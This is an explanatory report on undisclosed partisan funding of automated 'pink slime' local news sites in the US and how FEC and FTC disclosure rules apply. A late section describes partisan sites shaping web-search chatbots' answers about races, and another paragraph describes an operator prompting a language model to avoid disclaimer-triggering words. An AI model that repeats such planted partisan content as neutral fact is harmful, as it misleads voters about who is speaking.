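# Undisclosed partisan funding of machine-written local news: what FEC and FTC disclosure rules reach, and who should have to disclose

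## How partisan money becomes automated local news

A pink slime site presents itself as an independent local news outlet while political interests fund or run it without plainly telling readers. Allies of both American parties run such sites. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* traces the term "pink slime" to a meat-industry additive. The sites have names such as the Ann Arbor Times, the Mecklenburg Herald and the Peach State Post. They mix gas prices, local sports and press releases with articles that promote one party's candidates or attack the other's.

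The sites have spread while real local papers have closed. Royal and Napoli report in *Local Journalism without Journalists?* (2022), a study of the largest pink slime network, that more than 2,000 US newspapers closed over about fifteen years. Americans trust local news more than any other kind of journalism, which is much of its appeal to political funders. Voters who would discount a claim in a campaign ad can mistake it for reporting when it appears under a masthead with a town's name.

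Counts of these sites vary with who counts and what they include. The best-known count comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its *Sad Milestone* (2024) reports 1,265 pink slime sites in June 2024, compared with 1,213 surviving daily newspapers. About 45% of the sites were aimed at swing states, according to Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024). A later NewsGuard tracker, quoted in beSpacific's *Fake Local News Sites Tracker*, listed 1,268 sites.

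NewsGuard's count of 1,265 sites exceeds the number of newspapers only because it includes 64 sites that NewsGuard ties to a pro-Russian operator in Moscow. Without those, the total is 1,201, almost the same as the 1,202 that NewsGuard had counted by November 2022 in *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022). So the number of American-run sites seems to have barely changed over the next year and a half, although individual sites may have come and gone. Before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers told the news agency AFP that the number of sites had grown fast in recent years, according to a Finnish newspaper's version of the story, Demokraatti's *Poliittiset mainossivustot hämäävät USA-välivaalien äänestäjiä* (2026). Political groups certainly launched new sites for those elections, but NewsGuard's totals do not show rapid growth before them.

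### The agencies, the groups and the notices

Two federal agencies have rules that might apply. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law in federal elections, including the rules on who must disclose their political spending. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices in commerce, including misleading advertising.

The legal form of a group that pays for pink slime sites largely determines what the public can learn. A political committee must register with the FEC and report its donors because its major purpose is federal campaign activity. (Groups that work only in state races generally register with state agencies. People call both kinds PACs, short for "political action committees".) A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums but must spend independently of candidates. A 501(c)(4) group, named for a section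 of the tax code, is a tax-exempt advocacy nonprofit that generally need not name its donors, so journalists call its money "dark money".

When a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, not the original source, meaning the person or business that first earned the money. One Nation, a 501(c)(4) group that works with the Senate Republicans' super PAC, gave that super PAC more than $70 million in the 2026 election cycle, according to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*. The public can look up the gift but not the original source of the money.

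Debates about pink slime tend to run together three notices that answer different questions:

- Who paid for this? In election law the notice that answers is the disclaimer, the familiar "paid for by" line on a political ad.
- Who is endorsing this, and do they have a stake in it? The FTC's rules deal with this one. They cover advertising dressed up as an article, and praise from people whom the advertiser has paid.
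- Did a machine write it? An AI label answers that, and tells the reader nothing about money.

An article can need any one of these without needing the others. When software turns a public table of gas prices into a paragraph, the text is machine-written but has no political sponsor to disclose. An article that an advocacy group quietly financed needs no AI label if a reporter wrote every word. Another kind of disclosure, the report, doesn't appear with the article. It is a filing with the FEC that lists a group's spending and sometimes its donors. Like nonprofits' tax returns, reports are mostly used by journalists and researchers who go looking for them.

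One Nation runs the Alaska Navigator, a website that bills itself as "independent news covering the Last Frontier", and buys Facebook and Instagram ads for its articles. One Nation discloses in the ads that it paid for them, but not that it also owns the outlet. A careful reader who sees who bought the ad may still think the article comes from an unrelated outlet.

### Where the money comes from, and where the names appear

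Funders vary widely in how much they conceal, and One Nation is one of the more open. Popular Information found at least six of its sites, all in states with important Senate races in 2026: the Alaska Navigator, Maine Policy Updates, Ohio Pulse, Iowa Voice, the Peach State Post in Georgia and New Hampshire Daily. On the Alaska site, One Nation's name appears as publisher in small, faint type at the very bottom of the page, but the law allows One Nation, as a 501(c)(4) group, to keep its donors secret.

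Someone also seems to have tried to make the Alaska site look established. One Nation's web address for it dates from March 20, 2026, but the site carried an article dated January. The source code showed that someone had added the article with FakerPress, a tool for filling websites with dummy content. The Peach State Post ran the full text of a story by the Atlanta station 11Alive under its own name, with a "read more" link to the original and no sign of permission.

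Readers would have to consult public filings to learn who funds Metric Media, the largest network. Two businessmen, Bradley Cameron and Brian Timpone, launched more than a thousand of its sites before the 2020 election, and at its height the network had nearly 1,300. The fullest account of its finances is Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million* (2024), for which Priyanjana Bengani of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism combined campaign finance records with nonprofits' tax returns. She found that four PACs and four nonprofits made about 25 payments, totaling more than $14 million, to seven companies and other entities in the network in 2021 and 2022.

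About $7.5 million came from groups backed by the shipping magnate Richard Uihlein. One of them, the 501(c)(4) group Restoration of America, paid a company called Salvo Page $4.6 million for "research & consulting". Saving Arizona PAC, largely funded by the investor Peter Thiel, paid just under $250,000, most of it for printing and postage. Defend Texas Liberty, the oil billionaire Tim Dunn's PAC, paid $57,075. Dunn also held a managerial role at Pipeline Media, one of the companies that run the network.

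Nearly $5 million of the $14 million went from the network's own charity, the Metric Media Foundation, to the for-profit companies that publish the sites. Because that money moved within the network, the sum from outside groups was closer to $9 million. Donors Trust, a fund that passes on conservative donors' money, gave the foundation about $1.4 million in its first two years and nothing after that, so the source of the foundation's later income is still unclear.

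The filings also don't show how much clients paid for articles, because the same money bought robocalls, text messages, campaign websites and mailed newspapers, and a phrase like "research & consulting" could cover nearly anything. The payment most clearly tied to content is $900,000 for "content development and distribution" from the Institute for Citizen-Focused Service, a nonprofit staffed by former members of the first Trump administration. A 2020 *New York Times* investigation provides better evidence that clients ordered particular stories, since it found that Republican operatives had done so.

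PACs report their spending in close to real time, but nonprofits' tax returns become public one to two years later. Going by Columbia Journalism Review's breakdown, PACs account for about $3.3 million of the total, so more than three-quarters of the money came to light after the voters it might have influenced had voted. A partial count was possible sooner. In October 2022, Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6m election boost from PACs* reported roughly a ninth of the eventual figure.

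On the Democratic side, some of Courier Newsroom's funding also takes years to become public. Tara McGowan, a former Democratic strategist, started Courier in 2019 within her political nonprofit ACRONYM and moved it to her new company, Good Information Inc., in 2021. Its website names several funders, but not Planned Parenthood, which gave $250,000 between June 2021 and June 2022, or the Progressive State Leaders Committee, a group with close ties to the Democratic Attorneys General Association, which gave $715,000 in 2022 for "content creation and promotion". NOTUS, a Washington news site, found both payments in records that become public only years afterwards. It also found $2.5 million from a nonprofit of the financier George Soros. In 2022, the year of the committee's grant, a Courier site in Nevada ran a friendly interview with the Democratic candidate for attorney general and spent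 tens of thousands of dollars advertising its coverage there.

Courier's place in this group is disputed. The Tow Center, in Columbia Journalism Review's *The rise of partisan local newsrooms*, distinguishes pink slime networks, with their algorithmic stories and missing bylines, from partisan newsrooms that have real local connections and do solid reporting. NewsGuard includes Courier in its pink slime count. Courier rejects the label, and the FEC treated it as a media organization when a conservative group complained. The quality and origin of Courier's writing mostly set it apart from pink slime, but readers can't see the political money behind its outlets. This report includes Courier because that money is what matters for disclosure.

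Some networks disclose even less. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (October 2022) revealed at least 51 sites in ten swing states, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times. Their "About Us" pages named an owner, Local Report Inc., but the public could learn only that it had been formed in Florida the year before. The company answered questions in unsigned emails from a generic address. Six writers for the American Independent, a Washington outlet launched by the Democratic operative David Brock, had each written for most or all of the sites. The outlet names one of its own backers, the nonprofit arm of the Democratic super PAC American Bridge. The American Independent's executive editor described the relationship with Local Report as a "co-publishing agreement" and would not say who controlled the content.

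The California Courier does not name even a shell company, though its Facebook page reads, in part, "Our mission is transparency." It is unrelated to Courier Newsroom and to the Armenian-American paper of the same name. The Markup found apparent ties between the site and the Lincoln Club of Orange County, a conservative donor group. One of the site's few named writers describes himself as a content creator for the Lincoln Media Foundation, and the Courier's Facebook page promoted the foundation's documentary on the Palisades fire an hour after the foundation did. These links suggest that the club funds the site but fall well short of proving it. Nobody at the club, the foundation or the site answered questions.

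### How software fills the pages

Metric Media used templates to produce stories for local news sites that had no reporters. The operator starts with a public dataset that has a figure for every place, such as school enrollment by district or gas prices by town. A person writes one short story with blanks for the place names and numbers. A program then fills the blanks from each row of the dataset and sends each version to the site for that place. With a thousand sites, one template can yield a thousand "local" stories, and a thousand more from the next week's data, at almost no extra cost per story.

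The programs publish sentences without checking that they make sense. One headline reported that a Texas school district "saw a -5.33% decline". After Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan funded a nonprofit's grants to election offices in 2020, the network published a series of stories on how much the Democratic vote had risen in places that received them. The Democratic vote had fallen in Jasper County, South Carolina, but the Hilton Head Reporter reported that "Democrat support in Jasper rises -3%".

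Royal and Napoli measured how much of the network's output came from such templates. Every day from November 16, 2020 to February 1, 2021, their program visited 999 Metric Media outlets and recorded the stories on their front pages and in their news feeds. It collected about 217,000 different articles, and Royal and Napoli judged 97% of them automated. A single template about gas prices accounted for more than 20,000 articles, about twenty per site.

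The judgment rested mainly on bylines. Stories credited to "Metric Media News Service", or to the publication itself, turned out to follow fill-in-the-blank patterns, and the researchers wrote about 200 search patterns to sort them into families by headline. To check the sorting they compared articles within each family. They stripped out names and common words, and then divided the number of distinct words that two articles shared by the number of distinct words in both together:

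J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two articles with identical vocabularies score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. The average family scored 0.92. Royal and Napoli concede that they never saw the articles being produced, and that people could in principle have written 20,000 reports on gas prices. The category also includes about 2,500 press releases that the sites reprinted word for word. Neither point weakens the 97% figure much.

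It is less clear what the 97% means for readers, because only 1.31% of the automated stories ever appeared on a front page. The rest appeared in feeds or far down the page, where they made the site look busy. The few on the front page were mostly about politics. Two templates, one on state tax rates under Joe Biden's tax plan and one on the libertarian Cato Institute's grades for governors, accounted for 0.43% of the automated stories but 64% of their front-page appearances. In Georgia, two weeks after the 2020 election, the network ran 143 templated stories suggesting that counties were rejecting suspiciously few absentee ballots. A third of them made the front page, and most of those were still there in February.

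People wrote the remaining 3%, under 161 bylines, and the partisan work was concentrated there too. Each state had a "hub" site that covered state and national politics almost exclusively and supplied stories to the others. The hubs made up 5% of the network but supplied 43% of the stories on its front pages. Between the election and early January, about three-quarters of the human-written stories on the network's sites in Georgia, Wisconsin and Arizona concerned electoral fraud, compared with a median of 16% in a comparison group of other states. Automation in this network therefore mostly served to disguise the partisan content. A rule requiring an AI label on every machine-written story would have missed most of the political stories while labeling many reports on gas prices.

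*NELA-PS* (Horne and Gruppi, 2024) is a larger dataset of 7.9 million articles from 1,093 outlets in Metric Media and related networks, collected between March 2021 and January 2024. Horne and Gruppi did not calculate what share was automated, so the 97% remains the only direct measurement, and it covers eleven weeks at an unusual political moment. But their data show signs of automation. The average article was 134 words long, against 517 in a comparison set of genuine local outlets. The pink slime sites nearly all published about the same amount, as one would expect if a single program were feeding them, whereas real outlets vary widely. In January 2024, the 1,072 sites still online shared 16 internet addresses.

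Royal and Napoli quote the network's claim, on a company web page, of "over 5 million news articles every month", but Horne and Gruppi, who believe their dataset is nearly complete, found an average of around 230,000 a month across all the networks they followed.

### What language models changed

All of Royal and Napoli's data, and much of Horne and Gruppi's, predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Template software needs a tidy dataset and a person to write the template, and its stories all read alike. A language model can turn a press release, a rival's article or a list of talking points into a fluent story without a dataset or template, then write fifty more with different wording and a different town in each. It can write the political articles as well as the filler. Because the wording varies, the overlap test that worked well on Metric Media would catch much less.

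There is less evidence of how particular operators have used these tools than of what the tools can do. The clearest case is foreign. NewsGuard described the 64 fake local sites in the pro-Russian network, including "The Boston Times" and "The Miami Chronicle", as AI-aided work. *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024), an AFP report from the same month, described many of the hundreds of newly launched imitation outlets as AI-powered. By October 2026, according to Demokraatti, researchers were telling AFP that some operators of political pink slime sites used AI to produce their content. Kevin DeLuca, a Yale political scientist who studies the sites, told The Markup that AI would make it even harder for people to tell that no human reporter was behind a story. The Markup added that nobody can say whether any one publication uses it.

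For the American networks described here, the record looks like this:

| Network | Side it favors | Where the money's name appears | Machine writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One Nation's six sites | Republican | Owner in the site's footer; One Nation's own donors nowhere | Not shown. The Alaska article that Popular Information examined had no byline |
| Metric Media | Republican | Partly in PAC filings, mostly in tax returns one to two years later | Shown for templates; not shown for language models |
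| Courier Newsroom | Democratic | Some funders on its website, others in tax records years later | Not shown; it employs journalists |
| Local Report Inc. | Democratic | A company name on the "About Us" page, with no funder | Not shown. Named writers, plus material from other outlets |
| California Courier | Republican | Nowhere | Suspected at most; most stories lack a named author |

Only one of the five is a proven case of automated news, and the proof concerns an older technology. Missing bylines raise the suspicion of machine writing at One Nation's sites and the California Courier, but people also publish their own articles without bylines. Given how cheap and capable language models had become by 2026, it would be surprising if none of these operators used them. That is still a guess, and an enforcement agency would need stronger evidence.

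### How the articles reach readers

Very few people seem likely to visit these sites out of habit. When Royal and Napoli finished collecting data, the median front-page story on Metric Media's sites was 110 days old, and 761 of the 999 sites had no front-page story from the previous two weeks. After Metric Media took over a real newspaper, the Mount Vernon News in Ohio, the paper went several days without covering a water main break that forced the whole city to boil its water. The number of sites is therefore a poor measure of influence, which depends on how the operators push individual articles to people who were not looking for them.

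They mostly buy ads from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. One Nation had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 there to promote its six sites when Popular Information checked in the summer of 2026. The California Courier had spent more than $80,000 since 2021. Courier Newsroom spent far more. In October 2024 alone, it spent over $6 million on Meta ads, more than anyone except the Trump and Harris campaigns, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Courier Newsroom Spent Big on a Meta Ad Blitz in October*. That figure is the sum of the minimum spending listed for each ad, so the actual total was probably higher. Some of the ads sent people to Kamala Harris's campaign website rather than to journalism.

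Courier aims its ads with lists of email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. A former employee told NOTUS that Courier draws in persuadable voters with harmless lifestyle stories, then shows them political ones. Courier has claimed that $49,000 of promotion for its Iowa site produced a net gain of 3,300 votes. That would be about $15 a vote, which is very cheap, but the claim comes from Courier's own case studies about itself.

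Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan* reported in November 2026 that Democratic funders had similarly spent more than a million dollars that year on Meta ads for one Ohio site of NorthStar Civic Media. NorthStar promises "independent local reporting", and its founder had worked on Democratic campaigns. This spending is known because Meta publishes an archive of political ads. TikTok, where Courier has more than 300,000 followers, does not disclose ad spending, so the known totals are minimums.

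Metric Media relies less on targeted digital ads and more on printed papers sent by mail. Arizona homes received at least two editions of its Grand Canyon Times during the 2022 Senate campaign, while the super PAC backing the Republican candidate, Blake Masters, was advertising in it and paying one of the network's companies for printing and postage. In July 2023, ahead of a statewide referendum, Ohioans received copies of the Buckeye Reporter that called one side "communists" and attributed a fake statement to a group on that side. Masters lost despite the support, as did Darren Bailey, who ran for governor of Illinois with the backing of a PAC that Uihlein funded, and Donald Huffines, whom Dunn's PAC supported in a primary against the governor of Texas. No one can tell how the three would have done without the help.

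Local Report bought no digital ads. Its stories spread because political allies shared them. The Democratic parties of Georgia and Michigan and the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee all used them in their messages. A friendly headline from the "Tri-City Record" looks much better in a campaign email than a quotation from the campaign's own press release. In September 2022, a reporter at the Columbus Ledger-Enquirer accused one of the sites of lifting his work on Georgia's abortion ban. The same day, Stacey Abrams, the Democratic candidate for governor, shared the Local Report version. She later deleted the post and linked to the original.

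Chatbots give partisan sites another way to reach readers, one that needs neither ads nor allies. *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*, a September 2026 item in the news digest of the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), pointed to partisan sites posing as local outlets that were shaping chatbots' answers about key races. This could happen because a chatbot with web search builds its answer from the pages it finds, and there may be few pages about a congressional race in a district without a working newspaper. A site that almost nobody visits can then supply the wording of an answer that many people read. That answer does not include the "paid for by" line from a Facebook ad or the faint type at the bottom of the site's home page.

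## When election law requires a paid-for-by notice

Federal election law can require someone who pays for a political message to put a disclaimer on it and to report to the FEC. An article may trigger both duties, one or neither. The press exemption can free news outlets from both, but many articles on pink slime sites would not need it because they would trigger neither duty.

The disclaimer duty comes from the Federal Election Campaign Act. The relevant provision, in the U.S. Code's *Publication and distribution of statements and solicitations*, puts a heavier duty on political committees than on everyone else. The FEC's more detailed version is in the eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It comes down to four questions:

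1. Is the payer a political committee? If so, it must put a disclaimer on all its public communications, on any email that it sends in more than 500 similar copies, and on every website and app that it offers to the public. The subject doesn't matter.
2. If the payer is anyone else, is the item a public communication? This is the FEC's category of paid mass communication, and it takes in only some online material.
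3. Does that public communication contain express advocacy, meaning words that plainly urge the election or defeat of an identified candidate? If it does, or if it asks for contributions, it needs a disclaimer.
4. Is the item an electioneering communication? These are television and radio ads that mention a candidate shortly before an election, and they need a disclaimer even without express advocacy.

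"Candidate" here means a candidate for federal office. When Metric Media's papers backed a candidate for governor or took sides in a state referendum, only state law could require a notice, and it sometimes does. In 2016, Illinois voters complained about "faux newspapers" that companies linked to Brian Timpone, later a co-founder of Metric Media, had helped produce. The state board of elections found complaints against Liberty Principles PAC justified and told it to name itself as payer on future material. The FEC did not dismiss a federal complaint about the same papers until July 2019. The Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2019) gives as one reason that the articles about a congressional candidate had apparently cost so little.

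### Why the funder's own website falls outside

The current definition in the eCFR's *Public communication* covers broadcasting, newspapers, magazines, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and other "general public political advertising". Internet material counts only if someone has paid to place or promote it on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has changed its position on online political material several times. In 1995 it treated a political committee's website as public advertising. In 2002, after Congress rewrote the campaign finance laws without mentioning the internet, the FEC left online material out of its definition of "public communication". A federal judge ruled in 2004 that some of it clearly belonged there, so in 2006 the FEC added ads that people paid to place on someone else's website. It then struggled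 with how to fit a full notice into a small ad. Google asked in 2010 about search ads of 95 characters, and the FEC let its plan go ahead without explaining which rule allowed it. Facebook asked a similar question in 2011, but the commissioners could not reach the four votes needed to answer. The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022) traces this history and sets out the rule that came into force on March 1, 2023, more than eleven years after the FEC first asked for public comments.

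The 2023 rule extended the definition beyond websites to apps, devices and ad platforms. It also requires online disclaimers to be visible without clicking, in easily readable type, and to stay on screen for at least four seconds in a video. If a full disclaimer would fill more than 25% of the ad, the advertiser can use a short one that names the payer and leads to the full text in one click or tap.

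A year later, the Federal Election Commission's *Technological Modernization* (2024) added the words "or promoted". Until then, an advertiser could post a video on a social network for free, pay the network to show it to more people, and argue that it had never "placed" anything for a fee. *Technological Modernization* also confirmed that a communication does not count if the speaker's only costs are for creating it, or for publishing it through "a forum that he or she controls", which is the limit that matters most for pink slime.

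An article on the Alaska Navigator therefore needs no disclaimer under this rule, however much One Nation spent on it, because One Nation owns the site. The FEC originally justified the rule by comparing websites with television stations and newspapers. A speaker usually has to pay someone else to reach a station's or newspaper's audience, whereas people who visit the speaker's own website have chosen to hear from that speaker. That reasoning makes sense for a campaign's website, but much less for a site whose visitors think they are reading an independent newspaper.

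The wording of the statute might allow a broader rule. It requires a notice whenever any person pays for "communications expressly advocating" a candidate's election or defeat, and the list of media comes after the words about asking for contributions. The FEC applies the list to both, but the list could also be read as limiting only the requests for money. An article saying "vote for Sullivan" would then need a notice even on the payer's own site. However, the FEC's reading is long established, and the other one would reach a great many personal blogs.

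The rules are different when a political committee owns the site. If the Senate Republicans' super PAC, rather than One Nation, ran the Alaska Navigator, the whole site would need a disclaimer, even if it published only weather reports. The notice would have to be clear and conspicuous, and under the eCFR text a notice fails that standard if it is hard to read or easy to overlook. One Nation's small, faint type at the bottom of the page would probably fail.

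### When the funder pays someone else to publish

Unlike One Nation, Metric Media's clients don't own the sites that run their articles. A client who pays the network to run an article appears to have placed it for a fee on another person's website. If so, a PAC would need a disclaimer on every article it bought, and a 501(c)(4) group would need one on any article with express advocacy.

The network could cite an exception from the 2024 rule. According to the Federal Election Commission, a political committee does not make a public communication when it pays an individual to create a post, or to share one with that individual's followers, because the followers sought out that person's posts. A publisher might argue that it, too, decides what to show its own readers. This seems the weaker argument, because the FEC was writing about individuals, and a company that sells space for articles looks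 a lot like a company that sells space for ads. But anyone bringing a complaint would have to show that the money bought a particular article, which is hard when the invoice is for "research & consulting".

Because of the exception for individuals, a funder can also pay local personalities to share a pink slime article with their followers, and nobody has to tell the followers about the payment. In its *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (October 2025), the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to end the exception. The petition cites Chorus, a liberal nonprofit that reportedly offered Democratic influencers $8,000 a month on terms that kept the payments secret.

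In 2006, the FEC justified a similar exception for bloggers partly on the ground that campaigns already list such payments in their reports. The Campaign Legal Center answers that campaigns now pay agencies, which pay the influencers. The Biden and Harris campaign reported nearly $4 million for one influencer marketing agency in the 2024 election, and the public has no practical way to connect that money to any particular post. The same problem arises with payments to Metric Media. The FEC had not changed the disclaimer rule by July 2026.

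### Express advocacy

When the funder is not a political committee, whether an article needs a notice usually depends on whether it contains what the FEC defines as express advocacy. An article meets that definition if it uses phrases such as "vote for", "elect", "defeat" or "reject", or a slogan that can only mean the same thing. Lawyers call these "magic words", after a list in a footnote to the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Buckley v. Valeo*. An article without magic words still counts if a reasonable person could read it only as urging a candidate's election or defeat, taking limited account of outside events such as how near the election is. The electoral message has to be unmistakable, and the article doesn't count if reasonable people could disagree about whether it encourages a vote or something else.

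One Nation's Alaska site has published articles on both sides of the express advocacy line, or close to it. On June 10, 2026, when Republican Senator Dan Sullivan was in a close race against Democrat Mary Peltola, it ran "As Fentanyl Deaths Rise in Alaska, Sullivan Pushes Tougher Penalties and Enforcement". The article credited Sullivan with leading the fight against fentanyl trafficking, but Popular Information found that its only evidence was his vote for a bill that 84 senators had supported and that he had not sponsored. The article is one-sided and perhaps misleading, but it is almost certainly not express advocacy, because a reader could take it simply as praise for a senator's work.

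The same site ran "Opinion: Dan Sullivan has earned another term by delivering for Alaska". That headline has no magic words either. But only voters can give a senator another term, and it is hard to think of anything a reader could do in response except vote for him. The headline is therefore better read as express advocacy, though four commissioners might not agree.

A dispute over the political committee Last Best Place PAC shows how uncertain such judgments are. The committee had reported its ads as ordinary operating costs, but according to the complaint, at least one of them expressly urged a candidate's election or defeat. The FEC's lawyers recommended going ahead with the case. The commissioners instead voted four to two to dismiss it, according to the lawsuit that Campaign Legal Center (2024) filed in response. A federal judge set the dismissal aside in June 2025, according to the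 Federal Election Commission's *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC (24-02585)* (2025). The judge held only that the commissioners had explained themselves too poorly for a court to tell whether they had misread the law. By the time the FEC had to respond, it no longer had enough commissioners to act.

Reporters rarely tell readers how to vote, so the more closely a site imitates a newspaper, the less likely it is to use words that trigger a disclaimer. An operator could also instruct a language model never to use the magic words and automatically check thousands of articles for them.

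### Television and radio close to an election

Congress dealt with this problem in 2002, but only for broadcasting. The eCFR's *Electioneering communication* covers television and radio ads that clearly identify a federal candidate and run in the 60 days before a general election or the 30 days before a primary. For House and Senate races, at least 50,000 people in the district or state must be able to receive the ad. An ad can qualify even if it only praises the candidate and never mentions the election.

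The definition excludes everything printed, mailed, emailed or posted online. It also excludes ads that someone already has to report as campaign spending, so an ad that says "vote for Sullivan" falls under the rules for express advocacy. Even if the definition included websites, the fentanyl article would have needed no notice in June, but it would have needed one if published in October.

### One article in eight versions

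Suppose One Nation distributes the fentanyl article in four ways, each time in its original form and in a version that ends "Vote for Dan Sullivan". Assume that One Nation does not coordinate with his campaign, that neither version asks for contributions, and that the press exemption does not apply.

| How One Nation distributes it | Express advocacy? | Disclaimer due? | Report due? | Name the audience sees |
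| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) On the Alaska Navigator | No | No | No | One Nation, in the site's faint footer |
| (a) On the Alaska Navigator | Yes | No | Yes, above $250 | One Nation, in the site's faint footer |
| (b) Boosted on Meta | No | No | No | One Nation, because of Meta's own rules |
| (b) Boosted on Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes, above $250 | One Nation, on the ad |
| (c) Printed and mailed to more than 500 homes | No | No | No | Possibly nobody |
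| (c) Printed and mailed to more than 500 homes | Yes | Yes | Yes, above $250 | One Nation, in a printed box |
| (d) Adapted for television | No | Only within 60 or 30 days of an election | Only in the same period, above $10,000 | One Nation, spoken and in writing, when a disclaimer is due |
| (d) Adapted for television | Yes | Yes | Yes, above $250 | One Nation, spoken and in writing |

The dollar thresholds apply to total spending over the calendar year, not to each article. One article from a template or a language model may cost a few cents, but a group that spends more than $250 on express advocacy over the year has to report it.

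The reporting duty is broader than the disclaimer duty in version (a). A group must report its "independent expenditures", which are payments for express advocacy made without coordinating with a candidate, even when the payments are not for public communications. One Nation might therefore have to report an article to the FEC without having to put a notice on it. It is hard to decide how much of the website's hosting, staff and software costs to attribute to that one article.

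One Nation's name appeared on its ads for the fentanyl article because Meta requires a "paid for by" line on political ads, whether or not they contain express advocacy. Meta is a private company and could drop that requirement whenever it liked. Federal law would require the notice only if an ad included something like the "vote for" line, and even then the rule would cover only the ad that One Nation paid to place. As the rule is worded, the linked article needs no notice because it is a page on One Nation's own site. An operator could therefore keep the ad neutral, put the appeal for votes in the article, and argue that neither needs a disclaimer. That argument is weaker if the FEC treats the ad and the linked page as one message.

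Someone else may also pay to promote the article. Under the eCFR text, whoever pays to place an ad must include the disclaimer, even if another person wrote the ad. If a party committee paid to promote a story from Local Report, the network whose backers are unknown, readers would see the party's name but not learn who had paid for the story to be written.

In the mailed version, the disclaimer must appear in its own box, in readable type. It must give One Nation's full name and its address, phone number or website, and say that no candidate authorized the message. It doesn't have to be on the front page, so a household could see the masthead and a front-page story about fentanyl and throw the paper away before reaching the disclaimer. Federal law would require no notice if the paper didn't appeal for votes.

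Television has the strictest format. Someone must say, on screen or in a voice-over, that One Nation "is responsible for the content of this advertising", and the same information must appear in writing for at least four seconds. Outside the 60- and 30-day periods, the praise-only version needs no notice under election law, but separate broadcasting rules require stations to identify the sponsors of paid material.

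### A notice names the payer, not the payer's donors

Wherever the table shows a name, it is One Nation's, not a donor's, because the disclaimer rule requires only the name of whoever paid for the communication. A funder could conceal even more by creating a new group with a pleasant name for each election. "Paid for by Alaskans for Safe Communities" would satisfy the rule, but readers would learn very little from it.

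Reports can sometimes fill the gap, because a political committee must name in them everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. A group becomes a political committee if it raises or spends more than $1,000 a year to influence federal elections and its major purpose is federal campaign activity. Any serious group easily passes the $1,000 threshold, so disputes are about the major purpose, and a nonprofit can avoid committee status by spending enough on other things.

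A group that stays below that line still has to report independent expenditures of more than $250 in a year. It must report them within 48 hours once they reach $10,000, and within 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before an election. The group must disclose how much it spent, whom it paid and which candidate it supported or opposed. It must also name some donors, but for years the FEC interpreted this requirement very narrowly. Its regulation required a name only if the donor had given more than $200 to further the particular expenditure in the report. Almost no names appeared, because donors rarely give money for one specific ad.

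A federal court struck that regulation down in 2018, and the appeals court for Washington, D.C., agreed in 2020. Groups must now name donors who gave more than $200 to influence federal elections, whether or not they had a particular ad in mind. This is an improvement, but a donor who supports the group's "general mission" can still stay anonymous. Whether money is for elections or for the mission depends largely on what the group asked for and what the donor wrote, so careful wording by both can keep the donor's name undisclosed.

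Electioneering communications have separate thresholds. A group that spends more than $10,000 on them in a year must report within 24 hours, and the statute requires it to name donors who gave $1,000 or more. For corporations, including incorporated nonprofits, the FEC has limited this requirement to donors who gave for the purpose of furthering such ads, and the D.C. appeals court upheld that limit in 2016.

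Suppose a business owner gives One Nation $1 million for its general work, and One Nation spends $50,000 of it mailing the "Vote for Dan Sullivan" version to Alaskans. The paper and the report both name One Nation, and the report also lists the printer, but neither names the business owner. If the owner had instead given the $1 million to the Senate Republicans' super PAC, and the super PAC had mailed the paper, the owner's name would be in a public filing, though still not on the paper. If One Nation left out the appeal for votes, there would be no report either.

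### Correct the Record and the cost of unpaid posts

This assumes that the funder acts independently of the candidate. When a group coordinates its spending with a campaign, the law generally treats the spending as a contribution, which the campaign must report. Super PACs and corporations may not make such contributions. But in 2006 the FEC exempted unpaid internet communications from these rules, mainly so that bloggers would not have to work out the value of a post. A long lawsuit has tested how much spending the exemption covers.

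Correct the Record was a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and openly coordinated with her campaign. It spent close to $6 million on things such as polling, research, consultants, offices and media training. The group argued that all of these were "input costs" of unpaid online posts and therefore exempt (Owens and McCoy, 2024, *FEC to Reconsider Regulation of Free Online Political Advocacy*). The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in October 2016.

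The FEC's lawyers wanted to pursue the case, but in June 2019 the commissioners split two to two along party lines and dismissed it. The two Republicans held that overhead, polling and production costs all qualified for the exemption if they eventually led to something online. They worried that dividing up a speaker's expenses would destroy the exemption and discourage political speech. A Democratic commissioner thought their view would "swallow the coordination rules". The FEC needed four votes to defend the dismissal in court, but according to its *Statement of Reasons*, only three of the four sitting commissioners voted to do so. Correct the Record and the Clinton campaign had to defend it themselves.

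In July 2024, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C., ruled against the FEC. It accepted that the direct costs of unpaid online content are exempt, but not costs only loosely connected to a post. Judge Pillard noted that under the FEC's reading, a committee devoted entirely to coordinating with a campaign could keep its rent and internet bills undisclosed as long as it spent some of its time tweeting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clinton Campaign Case to Prompt Review of Disclosure Exemption*. The court told the FEC to "sketch the bounds" of the exemption.

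If a pink slime site coordinates with a campaign, the ruling seems to exempt the cost of writing and posting articles, but polls to choose the topics and travel by consultants would probably count as contributions. Automation again helps the operator, because the bill for a language model that drafts the articles looks like a direct cost of online content, and a site with no newsroom has much less rent and travel to justify. If the operator paid Meta to promote the articles, those ads would not be exempt, because the exemption covers only unpaid content.

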